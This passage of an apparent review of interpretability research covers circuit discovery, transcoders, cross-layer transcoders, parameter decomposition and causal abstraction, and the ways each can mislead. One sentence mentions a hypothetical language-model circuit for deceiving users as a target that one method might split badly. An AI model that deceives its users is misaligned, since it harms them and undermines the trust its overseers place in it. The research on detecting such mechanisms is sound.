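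Bayat Makou and colleagues ran each circuit on the other groups of words and found that its apparent specialization disappeared, so they call it *phantom specialization*. Edges found for only one group improved performance on all groups. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most groups alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions between rare and common words also left the copying intact.

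Redundancy can produce this result. The network from the previous section copies its input into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Suppose ACDC replaces deleted signals with 0 and tries deleting A first. The output doesn't change, because B still carries the input, so ACDC removes A. Deleting B would now break the network, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC starts with B, it keeps A instead. Several circuits can therefore fit one network equally well, and in a large network slight differences between prompts may determine which one the method finds. Even repeated searches with words from the same group gave different circuits.

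To check whether the tests could detect specialization, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. The same tests found two mechanisms in these models, though they could still miss very small differences or differences inside a single component. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave results similar to those from the copying task.

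Results also depend on how researchers isolate a circuit. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes any of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. With the coarser method, nearly every circuit looks good, and differences between circuits are hard to see.

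Rai and colleagues count limited edge overlap between circuits as further evidence of separate mechanisms, alongside failed transfer, while Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that structural differences alone are not enough to show this. Overlap is the number of shared edges divided by the number found in either circuit. Even in Rai and colleagues' data, it is a weak guide to transfer. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs of circuits that worked on each other's prompts, 0.55 for pairs where only one did, and 0.45 for pairs where neither did. Running each circuit on the other's prompts is more informative, but a circuit may succeed either because the prompts share a mechanism or because it contains both mechanisms, as the circuit from the mixed tasks did.

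*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt that a model answered correctly, and found that the circuits clustered by prompt format. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that the study didn't test whether circuits from one cluster work on prompts from another, so the clusters could reflect different mechanisms or be another case of phantom specialization.

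Rai and colleagues suggest clustering prompts by which edges matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each cluster. In all 7 pairs where neither circuit had transferred, this method put the two variants into different clusters. The resulting circuits clearly covered different variants in 4 of these pairs, compared with 2 for random groups. For the other pairs, clustering wasn't consistently better than random grouping. The researchers treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms, which seems right given these results.

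### Certified circuits

If a circuit changes whenever a few examples are swapped, some of its components probably reflect those examples. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) remove such components and prove that the rest are stable. Their method works with any procedure for finding circuits. It makes 1,000 random copies of the discovery set, deleting each example with a fixed probability p, and finds a circuit on each copy. A component stays in the final circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of these circuits. If it is absent from more than a share τ, the method certifies that it is out. Otherwise the method *abstains* and also leaves the component out.

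In their experiments on images, p is 0.6 and τ is 0.95. Suppose a component appears in over 95% of the circuits, and someone then replaces one example in the discovery set. In 60% of the random copies that example is missing anyway, so those copies are the same as before. The replacement can affect at most the other 40%. Even if all of these turned against the component, it would still appear in more than 95 − 40 = 55% of circuits and keep its majority. With r replaced examples, the share of unaffected copies is at least pʳ, so the majority is safe as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least 0.5. Solving for r gives the formula in the theorem:

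r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. For p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing one example. Because the method estimates the shares from random copies, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. Deleting 99% of the examples each time would raise r to 59, but each search would have only a hundredth of the data.

A guarantee about one example is little evidence of how a circuit will perform on new kinds of input, so Anani and colleagues tested that separately. They found circuits in ResNet-101, an image classifier, for 100 classes of objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They then tested the circuits on other image collections, including ImageNet-C, which has corrupted pictures, and ImageNet-A, which has pictures that classifiers tend to get wrong. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

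| Images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 78 | 83 | 95 |
| ImageNet-C | 57 | 72 | 92 |
| OOD-CV | 20 | 73 | 93 |
| ImageNet-A | 7 | 60 | 94 |

The certified circuits are also 15% to 52% smaller than the ordinary ones. In the circuit for "digital watch", the method kept neurons that respond to dials and watch faces and abstained on many that respond to hands and wrists. When the researchers repeated the search on the other image collections, certified circuits usually changed less than ordinary ones did.

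But these figures measure accuracy, and an explanation should match the network's output even when that output is wrong. On ImageNet-A, the network classifies 7% of the images correctly and the certified circuits 94%, so the two must disagree on at least 87% of them. The test also runs each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that labeled every picture a crocodile would get a perfect score. The circuits may well have isolated what the network has learned about crocodiles, but the table doesn't show that they explain how the network processes an unfamiliar picture of one.

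The results for GPT-2 small are easier to interpret because the full network is mostly right. On out-of-distribution IOI prompts, the network scored 98%, the ordinary circuit 99%, and the certified circuit 100% with 40% fewer edges. On a harder version, the scores were 79%, 85% and 91%. On a task about comparing years, all three scored 100%, and the certified circuit had 80% fewer edges. The researchers chose p and τ separately for each language task and reported each circuit at its best size, which probably inflates the results somewhat.

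Testing for stability also can't remove a shortcut that all the examples share. If every crocodile in the discovery set were lying in water, neurons for water could appear in the circuits for nearly every random copy, and the method would certify them.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers use faithfulness both to report on circuits and to choose between them, and the choice depends on what they replace the missing signals with. Seth and colleagues note that switching from one kind of ablation to another can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether faithfulness scores identify the better of two existing circuits of the same size.

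They compare two scores. The first, F, is the kind of faithfulness score that discovery methods try to maximize:

F = −(average over validation prompts of KL(network ‖ circuit))

KL divergence measures how far the circuit's probabilities for the possible answers are from the network's. It is zero if they are identical, so F is at most zero and a higher F is better. The second score, Q, is the percentage of held-out prompts on which the circuit's top answer matches the network's, even when the network is wrong. For the task about years, Q instead counts answers that name a later year than the one in the prompt. Geng and colleagues call it *misranking* when one circuit has a higher F than another but a lower Q.

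They ran four discovery methods 30 times each on four tasks, including IOI, and compared circuits found by the same method for the same task. The table shows how often F misranked a pair and the average loss in Q, in percentage points, for the misranked pairs. F replaces missing signals with signals from other prompts (resampling) in the first column and with zero in the second.

| Discovery method | Misranked, resampling | Misranked, zero |
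| --- | --- | --- |
| EAP | 15.9% (loss 1.8) | 44.1% (loss 4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (loss 1.1) | 37.6% (loss 1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (loss 0.9) | 39.9% (loss 1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (loss 2.0) | 42.9% (loss 11.8) |

Under resampling, F ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, but that circuit was typically not much worse. The researchers ran each of the 100 held-out prompts with signals from three other prompts, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of one point is three answers out of 300. Some losses were much larger, especially when the researchers made circuits by randomly swapping components of known ones and then scored them with zeros instead of signals from other prompts. On the task about years, F misranked 53% of those pairs, with an average loss of 26 points.

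Some misranking would occur even if the replaced signals did no harm, because F and Q measure different things. Suppose the network gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49. A circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 has a KL divergence of 0.0008 from the network but the wrong top answer. Another circuit gives them 0.90 and 0.10, which keeps the right top answer but raises the divergence to 0.49. The first circuit scores better on F and the second on Q, and it isn't obvious that Q is the better measure.

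Geng and colleagues argue that much of the problem is *context distortion*. A circuit's components normally receive signals from the rest of the network, and replacing those signals makes the components operate under unusual conditions. A circuit can then score well because it works with the replacement signals, as the IOI circuit did with two Marys.

To test this, they chose 100 pairs that F misranked on both validation and held-out prompts, with a loss in Q of at least 0.5 points. For each pair, they restored some of the network's original signals outside the two circuits, trying up to 50 random selections. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection made F prefer the better circuit on both sets of prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough. The reversed pairs included 49 of the 50 that were misranked under resampling, so even signals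 from real prompts can evidently distort the comparison.

Q has the same weakness, though, because it also replaces the signals outside each circuit with signals from other prompts. A "better" circuit is therefore only better under resampling, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the network's answers without being its mechanism. They also don't offer restoration as a new score, because the restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not have computed itself. If all of the signals were restored, every circuit would reproduce the network's output exactly, so good and bad circuits would score the same.

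## Does a simplified copy of a network behave like the network on new inputs?

A circuit keeps some of the target network's own components. Researchers can also replace a component with something simpler that does roughly the same job, then study this simplified copy instead of the network. The copy runs on any input, so we can easily test it by giving new inputs to both it and the network and counting how often their outputs agree.

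### Brackets in four dimensions

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers on strings of brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep, and tested them on predicting closing brackets. Predicting a closing bracket requires finding the most recent opening bracket that is still open. The trained networks apparently do this in two steps. The first layer computes the nesting depth of each position, and the attention head in the second layer attends to the most recent bracket at the current depth.

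An attention head computes a list of numbers called a *query* for the current position and another list, a *key*, for each position it can attend to. It multiplies the query and a key entry by entry, adds up the products, and converts the resulting scores into shares of attention that sum to 1. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's head in three ways:

- Projection: they collected queries and keys from 1,000 training strings, found the directions in which these vary most, and kept only the first few.
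- Clustering: they sorted the same queries and keys into groups and replaced each one with the centre of the nearest group.
- One-hot attention: they gave all the attention to the position with the highest score, which requires no data.

With only four dimensions, the projected copy made the same prediction as the network nearly 100% of the time on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training with other bracket types. On new patterns, the network was still almost always right, but the copy's predictions differed considerably from the network's. Anyone who relied on this copy, or on one simplified by clustering, would have underestimated how well the network generalizes.

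By contrast, the copy with one-hot attention matched the network on new patterns but not on strings nested more deeply than any in training. On these deeper strings, the network got about 75% of the closing brackets right, and the copy did slightly better. In many of its errors, the network attended most to the correct bracket but also too much to others, which the copy ignores.

The projected copies probably failed because projection keeps the directions that vary most, and the network may also depend on directions that vary little. Suppose one direction separates odd from even depths, with values of 3 and −3, and another separates depth 2 from depth 4, with values of 0.3 and −0.3. The first accounts for 9/9.09, or 99%, of the variation, so projecting onto it alone seems to lose almost nothing. The projection also works on any string that never reaches depth 4, but it can't tell depths 2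 and 4 apart. Friedman and colleagues found signs of something similar. Their networks' keys strongly encode whether a depth is odd or even, and an eight-dimensional copy did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the network succeeded. Adding deeper strings to the discovery set might help, but not if the relevant feature still varies too little for the projection to keep it.

They found a similar gap in larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. They projected one attention head at a time and compared predictions on characters the network got right. Agreement was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. It was no lower on Java code with deeper nesting than in training, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to the next bracket. The gap was largest for names that had already appeared in the function, where projecting one head to 16 dimensions cut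 agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. That head seems to be an induction head, so the copy underestimates how well the network can repeat a name in an unfamiliar language.

A copy can also fail on inputs that combine familiar properties in a new way. In an example from *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), the training data combined concept 1 with concept 2, and 2 with 3, but never 1 with 3. Sparse autoencoders failed to reconstruct inputs that combined 1 and 3, even when they had learned the correct concepts. Sparse coding, which searches for the best few features for each input instead of using a trained encoder, recovered all three concepts.

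### A stored data point

Sparse autoencoders rebuild a layer's activations from those same activations. A *transcoder* has a similar design, but it predicts a layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to trace circuits through layers of neurons, and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as autoencoders on models with up to 1.4 billion weights. Olah writes that he underappreciated at the time how radical the change from autoencoders to transcoders was. An autoencoder only has to describe what the activations contain, while a transcoder imitates the layer's computation and can produce the same outputs in a different way than the layer does.

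His example is a network that takes a list of numbers and removes their minus signs:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For xᵢ = −0.5, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.5. Olah trained transcoders on inputs whose entries were either 0 or random numbers between −1 and 1, and they learned almost exactly these two features for each position. He then made one particular input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a new feature, which adds this to the output:

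p × ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

With λ = 1 and b = 2, the sum for the input p is 3, and the feature contributes 1 to each of the first three outputs, which matches the network exactly. For (1, 1, 0, …), the feature contributes nothing. For (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0, …), it contributes 0.7 to each of those outputs, but the network gives 0.9, so other features would have to supply the remaining 0.2. The transcoder has memorized p, although the network processes p like any other input.

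Such a feature appears only if the training data repeats an input and the training penalizes active features. The general solution needs three active features for p, one for each 1 in it, while the stored answer needs only one. Olah varied the repetition and the penalty and found that their product determines whether the transcoder memorizes. Real transcoders usually meet both conditions, since large text collections contain many repeated passages.

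The outputs for p can't reveal the stored answer because they are correct, but small changes to the input can. In the network, raising x₁ slightly changes only y₁. In the copy, it changes y₁, y₂ and y₃ together. The *Jacobian* is the table of all such sensitivities, with a row for each output and a column for each input. For the first three positions at p, with λ = 1, the two tables are:

| | Network: x₁, x₂, x₃ | Copy: x₁, x₂, x₃ |
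| --- | --- | --- |
| y₁ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| y₂ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| y₃ | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Olah's proposed fix, *Jacobian matching*, adds the sum of the squared differences between the two tables to the training loss. Here that sum is 6. Computing the full tables for a large layer would take far too much computation, but training can instead compare how the network and the copy respond to random small changes v, because the average of ‖J_network v − J_copy v‖² is proportional to the same sum. In the toy example, this removed the stored data point but left some other features slightly distorted.

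Olah presents these results as preliminary and points out two problems. First, a transcoder can artificially improve its Jacobian match by using features that have large weights but barely activate, which change its Jacobian with almost no loss of sparsity. Second, a perfect match may be undesirable, because networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several shared neurons. If a feature uses ten neurons, the network's Jacobian also contains traces of whatever else those neurons help represent, and a good explanation of the feature should leave these out.

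### Transcoders of language models

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, took transcoders that researchers already use and measured the cosine similarity between each transcoder's Jacobian and that of the layer it replaces, where 1 means identical up to scale. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, it was about 0.3. Nearly all of this came from *neuron features*, their term for features with almost the same input and output directions as a single neuron in the original layer. These features alone also reached 0.3, while all the others together reached only about 0.05.

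The other features also depended more on the random seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared pairs of transcoders trained from different seeds, as Paulo and Belrose had done with autoencoders. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a match in the other transcoder, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, the number of matches rose only to 22,000. The layer has about 20,500 neurons if we count positive and negative activations separately, so the transcoder reliably found about as many features as the layer has neurons.

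A copy that keeps only the strongest neurons for each token, with a small trained correction, reproduced the layer's activations much less accurately than a transcoder did. Yet with this copy in place, the model's final predictions stayed closer to the original ones. Some of what a transcoder learns therefore helps it reproduce activations without affecting what the model does. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, ablating the contributions of a small set of neuron features cut accuracy on addition from 94% to 31%.

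A similarity of 0.3 doesn't prove that the rest of a transcoder matches nothing in the model. If Olah is right about shared neurons, even a perfect explanation would score below 1, and nobody knows how far below. The Jacobian also measures only the effects of very small changes. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features for common two-word phrases that no single neuron picks out, though they are unsure whether the model really represents them.

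*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested transcoders and sparse autoencoders on a transformer whose true features were known, and the transcoder recovered those features more accurately. Its output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true ones, compared with 0.47 for the sparse autoencoder. According to the paper, an autoencoder can rebuild its target from any convenient set of features because it receives that target as input, while a transcoder has to reproduce what the layer does to many different inputs, which restricts its choice of features. With an average similarity of 0.71, many of the transcoder's features could still be wrong.

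### Copies that skip a step

An ordinary transcoder copies one layer. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method to trace how Anthropic's models produce an answer. Networks often repeat or strengthen the same signal over several layers, and a cross-layer transcoder can represent that signal with a single feature, which makes the explanations shorter. In one comparison, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for ordinary transcoders.

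When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the neuron layers of an 18-layer model with their largest copy, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts. They tested only prompts that the model got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement may be higher on easier text. Errors accumulate because each layer of the copy receives approximations from the layers before it, and these differ from anything in its training data. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) measured the effect of replacing more layers in CLIP, a model that links images with text. Replacing the last two layers changed 2.5% of its classifications, and replacing all twelve changed 35%.

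To explain a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add a correction at each layer of the simplified copy so that it matches the model exactly. They also hold fixed which positions the model attends to. The corrected copy always gives the same output as the model on that prompt, so this agreement is no evidence that it works the same way. They therefore change a feature's activation in both the copy and the model and compare the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. They warn that even a copy with no error on its training data could have learned a different function and fail on out-of-distribution inputs.

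They found one possible case themselves. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then strengthening each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer version didn't show this mutual strengthening. If the model works the way the ordinary transcoders showed, the cross-layer copy misrepresents its internal steps.

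*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, demonstrates the problem in a toy network whose true steps are known. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. True is 1 and false is −1, so there are 16 possible inputs. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

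If a is true and b is false, then e is 1 and f is 0. The second layer has one neuron, ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both XORs are true.

A cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs, using eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true and wrote out every result, including the final one. The other four activated on inputs for which one XOR is false and cancelled the corresponding values. Together they form a lookup table from the inputs directly to the final answer. The network's single second-layer neuron, by contrast, computes that answer from e, f, g and h, and cutting the connection between the layers destroys the answer. Ordinary transcoders trained on the same network recovered both steps.

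The penalty on active features explains why training favours the table. Ameisen and colleagues use

penalty = λ Σ tanh(c × ‖Wᵢ‖ × aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i, and ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of its output weights for all layers, joined into one list. The constants λ and c set the strength of the penalty, and tanh rises and then levels off at 1. Suppose c and aᵢ are 1 and the output weights for each layer have length 1. A feature that writes to one layer has a penalty of tanh(1), or 0.76, in units of λ. If it also writes to a second layer, the length becomes √2 and the penalty rises to 0.89. Using a separate feature for the second layer instead would bring the total to 1.52. The penalty is therefore smaller when an early feature writes the final answer than when a later feature computes it. Some transcoders limit the number of active features instead, and then the extra outputs add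 no penalty.

An expression with ten XORs instead of two would need 1,024 table entries, while the network would need only 21 neurons. The penalty doesn't grow with the table, since only one entry is active at a time, but the copy eventually runs out of features. A transcoder may therefore have to learn more of the real steps in a language model than in a toy network.

Tests on language models give indirect evidence that cross-layer transcoders omit steps there too. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders otherwise trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the influence on the answer came from features in the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder. With ordinary transcoders, the influence built up steadily through the model.

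Ordinary and cross-layer transcoders can also give conflicting accounts of the same answer. Gemma 2 2B has memorized the MIT software licence and completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". In the ordinary transcoders' account, this answer comes partly from features for lists of present-tense verbs, which work together with features specific to the licence. The verb features also activated on 11 of 20 new prompts that contained such lists and on none of 20 others. Reversing them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect in an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no such features, and its circuit looked like pure recall of a memorized text. Given the effect of reversing the verb features, the model probably uses something general that the cross-layer transcoder missed. But one missing feature could be an ordinary gap in a transcoder, and nobody knows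 the model's true steps well enough to say that the ordinary transcoders' account is correct.

A critic could also object that the skipped step in the toy network is harmless as long as the copy predicts the right outputs. Some arithmetic shows how far that is true. We can write a one-step copy of the final answer by hand as the sum of four features:

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

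It agrees with the network on all 16 inputs, and even on every input with values between −1 and 1. Outside that range it can fail. For a = b = 0, c = 1.5 and d = −1.5, the network outputs 1 and the copy outputs 0. Testing on thousands of new inputs from the usual range would never expose the difference, but setting e, f, g and h to zero would do so at once. (Whether an explanation should have to get the steps right if its predictions are always correct is a further question.)

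The simplest proposed repair is to penalize each layer's output weights separately, so that writing to two layers incurs the same penalty as using two features. An informal trial on Qwen 3 models barely changed how active features were distributed across layers. Another proposal is to let features write only to the next few layers, which would also reduce the compute needed for training but could still hide steps within that range. In two open cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any neuron (correlations of −0.59 to −0.93). They take this as preliminary evidence that the connections between layers don't reflect the model's own computation.

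### Splitting up the weights

All of these copies learn new weights, so they can compute things in ways that the network doesn't. *Parameter decomposition* avoids this by splitting the network's own weights into pieces that add up to the original. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) used it to recover known mechanisms in toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended it to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights.

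Each piece is a matrix that reads one direction in the activations and writes to one other. For every token, an auxiliary network gives each piece an importance between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 has to stay fully active, while one with importance 0 should make no difference, so training sets the latter to arbitrary strengths between 0 and 1 and penalizes any change in the model's output. Some of these strengths are random, and a search procedure chooses others to change the output as much as possible. Training also rewards decompositions that need few pieces for each token.

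Varying the strengths matters because a decomposition could otherwise become a lookup table too. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 3, and the data contain only the inputs 1 and 2. A memorizing decomposition could have one piece of weight 3 for the input 1, another piece of weight 3 for the input 2, and a leftover piece of weight −3, so that the weights still add up to 3. Both outputs are correct when only the matching piece is active. But turning on the second piece as well for the input 1 changes the output from 3 to 6, so the decomposition fails the test. A decomposition that uses a single piece of weight 3 for both inputs passes.

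The same requirement should make a decomposition less likely to divide one general feature into many narrow ones, a common problem with transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but no feature of their copy was active on all twelve. Features also seemed to become more specific as the copy grew. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of pieces available to their decomposition by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. When they gave transcoders more features, the number in use grew almost in proportion.

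The main decomposition had about 10,000 pieces in use, and each token needed 205 on average. With only the important pieces active, the model's prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about the original model's error after 12% of its training. In a separate test that replaced only the model's four layers of neurons, the decomposition raised the error less than transcoders of similar sparsity. But the comparison favoured the decomposition, which was trained directly on the model's final output, and the advantage disappeared when transcoders were trained the same way. Those transcoders did worse on a measure they weren't trained on, while the decomposition's performance declined less.

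The choice of test can greatly affect the explanation. In one example, the model predicts a closing angle bracket after "< u , v". Fourteen pieces were enough to make this prediction with every other piece switched off, but the prediction failed completely when the search procedure could set the strengths of the others. The explanation that survived this stricter test was much larger. Ablating just two of the 14 pieces in the full model cut the probability of the bracket from 0.55 to 0.05, so the 14 pieces were part of the mechanism, but a circuit search that removes everything else at once would have accepted them as the whole mechanism.

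The decomposition also fails if the search for damaging strengths runs long enough. The KL divergence between the decomposed model and the original was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40 after 320 steps, by which point the two had almost nothing in common. Bushnaq and colleagues think a better decomposition would resist longer searches, but not every search, because a search can always add up tiny effects from thousands of pieces that hardly matter. They don't know how much resistance is enough for explanations of single inputs to combine into an accurate account of the whole model.

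In an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one commenter questioned its reliance on pieces that matter for only a small share of tokens. The circuits researchers most want to find, such as one for deceiving users, might be active on many tokens. A method that rewards rarely used pieces could then divide such a circuit badly. A model with 67 million weights is probably too small to contain a circuit like this on which to test the method.

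## Can a test by intervention be passed by memorizing?

Transcoders and weight decompositions divide a network's computation into pieces that researchers then have to interpret. Researchers can instead start with an interpretation, by writing down an algorithm and testing whether the network carries it out. The standard criterion is *causal abstraction*, under which an algorithm explains a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. This is stricter than comparing outputs, because an algorithm that produces the same outputs through different steps should fail. But researchers usually have to train the alignment map that matches variables to parts of the network, and a trained map can memorize.

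### One swap on the equality task

A common example task takes four objects and asks whether (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm computes two variables, L (whether x₁ = x₂) and R (whether x₃ = x₄), and answers yes if L and R agree.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a hand-built network for this task. In slightly simplified form, its first layer has four units:

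a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), b = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), c = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), d = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

Let p = a + b, which is the size of the difference in the first pair, and q = c + d, which is the same for the second pair. The later layers compute

y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

and the network answers yes if y is 0. If only the second pair differs, say by 5, then y is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05 and the answer is no. If both pairs differ by similar amounts, the subtracted term is larger, so y is 0 and the answer is yes.

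The proposed alignment matches L with units a and b, and R with units c and d. We can test L with one interchange intervention. The base input is (5, 5, 2, 7), for which L is true, R is false and the answer is no. The source input is (3, 1, 4, 4), for which L is false. In the algorithm, we replace the base's L with the source's. L and R are now both false, so the algorithm answers yes. In the network, we record a = 2 and b = 0 on the source input, then run the base input with a and b held at these values. Now p is 2 and q is 5, so y = ReLU(3 − 6.93) = 0, and the network answers yes, as the algorithm does.

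One successful swap proves little. If we had wrongly matched L with unit a alone, this swap would still have succeeded, because b is 0 for both inputs. It would fail with (1, 3, 4, 4) as the source, because a is 0 there and swapping it changes nothing, so the network keeps answering no while the algorithm answers yes. Researchers therefore run thousands of swaps and report the *interchange-intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. It measures how faithful the outputs are when internal steps are changed. On a yes-or-no task, chance accuracy is typically about 50%.

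The full requirement is that for every permitted intervention i on the network,

τ(network's state under i) = algorithm's state under ω(i)

where τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm.

### Training the alignment map

In a trained network, a variable rarely has its own units. Suppose two units hold u = m + n and v = m − n, where m and n are the variables we care about. The base has m = 1 and n = 2, so u = 3 and v = −1. The source has m = 5 and n = 0, so u = v = 5. Copying only u from the source into the base gives u = 5 and v = −1, which corresponds to m = 2 and n = 3 and matches neither input. But if we first convert the units to m = (u + v)/2 and n = (u − v)/2, copy m from the source, and convert back, we get u = 7 and v = 3, which is the intended state of m = 5 and n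 = 2.

*Distributed alignment search* learns such a conversion. Researchers choose a layer and decide how many coordinates each variable gets. They then train a rotation of the layer's activations by repeating these steps:

1. Run the network on a base and a source input, and rotate both sets of activations.
2. Replace the variable's coordinates in the base with those from the source.
3. Rotate back and let the network finish its computation.
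4. Adjust the rotation to make the algorithm's answer more likely, leaving the network's own weights alone.

If h_b and h_s are the activations for the base and the source, the new activations are

h = W⁻¹[(I − D)W h_b + D W h_s]

where W is the rotation, I leaves every coordinate unchanged and D keeps only the variable's coordinates. Geiger and colleagues report that a network trained on the equality task had no groups of units that matched L and R, but that a rotation was enough to find them.

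The algorithm's answers serve as training labels here, so the map may learn to produce those answers instead of finding variables that the network uses. Restricting the map to a rotation limits how much it can learn, but causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction, and some networks seem to need a more flexible map. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence can store a symbol in the direction of their activations and the symbol's position in the activations' magnitude, and no rotation can separate the two. The obvious remedy is to allow any invertible map.

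### A map for every algorithm

That remedy makes the test worthless, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. With unrestricted maps, any algorithm that solves a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it, whatever steps the network takes. Their theorem covers the interventions that alignment search uses, which insert values from other inputs. It rests on five assumptions:

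- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is true of texts and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same state in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some state that makes the network give it.
- The network is large enough to give each variable its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

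These conditions are fairly mild. The paper proves, for instance, that a transformer with random weights almost surely meets the second one if we ignore rounding.

A small case shows how the proof works. If each object in the equality task is either 0 or 1, there are 16 possible inputs, which we can number. Suppose a layer has two units, and the map translates the layer's state on input n into the coordinates (n, n). We assign the first coordinate to L and keep the second as a spare. Each coordinate identifies the input, so we can use the first to look up the value of L, or of any other variable in any other algorithm.

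Swapping the first coordinate of input n for that of input m gives (m, n), which never occurs without a swap unless m and n are equal. There are 16 × 16 − 16 = 240 such combinations. For each one, we compute the algorithm's answer, pick an unused state of the layer that makes the network give that answer, and have the map translate (m, n) back into that state, so every swap succeeds. The full proof repeats this layer by layer, and it works for infinitely many inputs because a layer has far more possible states than there are inputs.

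The map is therefore a table with 240 rows, and it uses the later layers only to output answers we worked out in advance. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Held-out inputs can expose a table built from only some of the inputs, but not a complete table, because it already has a row for every swap.

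### Random networks that pass

To find out what happens in practice, the researchers trained non-linear maps built from reversible neural networks. The objects in their equality task were lists of four numbers, and the target network had three layers of 16 units and over 99% accuracy. How well each layer matched L and R depended on the choice of map. With rotations, the match was much worse in the third layer than in the first two, from which an analyst would normally conclude that the network computes the two variables early and then merges them. With non-linear maps, the match was almost perfect in all three layers. On networks with random weights, the most complex maps still reached over 80% on held-out swaps.

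Two algorithms for another task always give the same answer, "(P and Q) or (Q and S)" and "Q and (P or S)", where P, Q and S each state that two objects are equal. With rotations, the second algorithm scored higher, particularly in later layers, where the first fell to about 50%. With non-linear maps, both were almost perfect, so the test could no longer distinguish between them.

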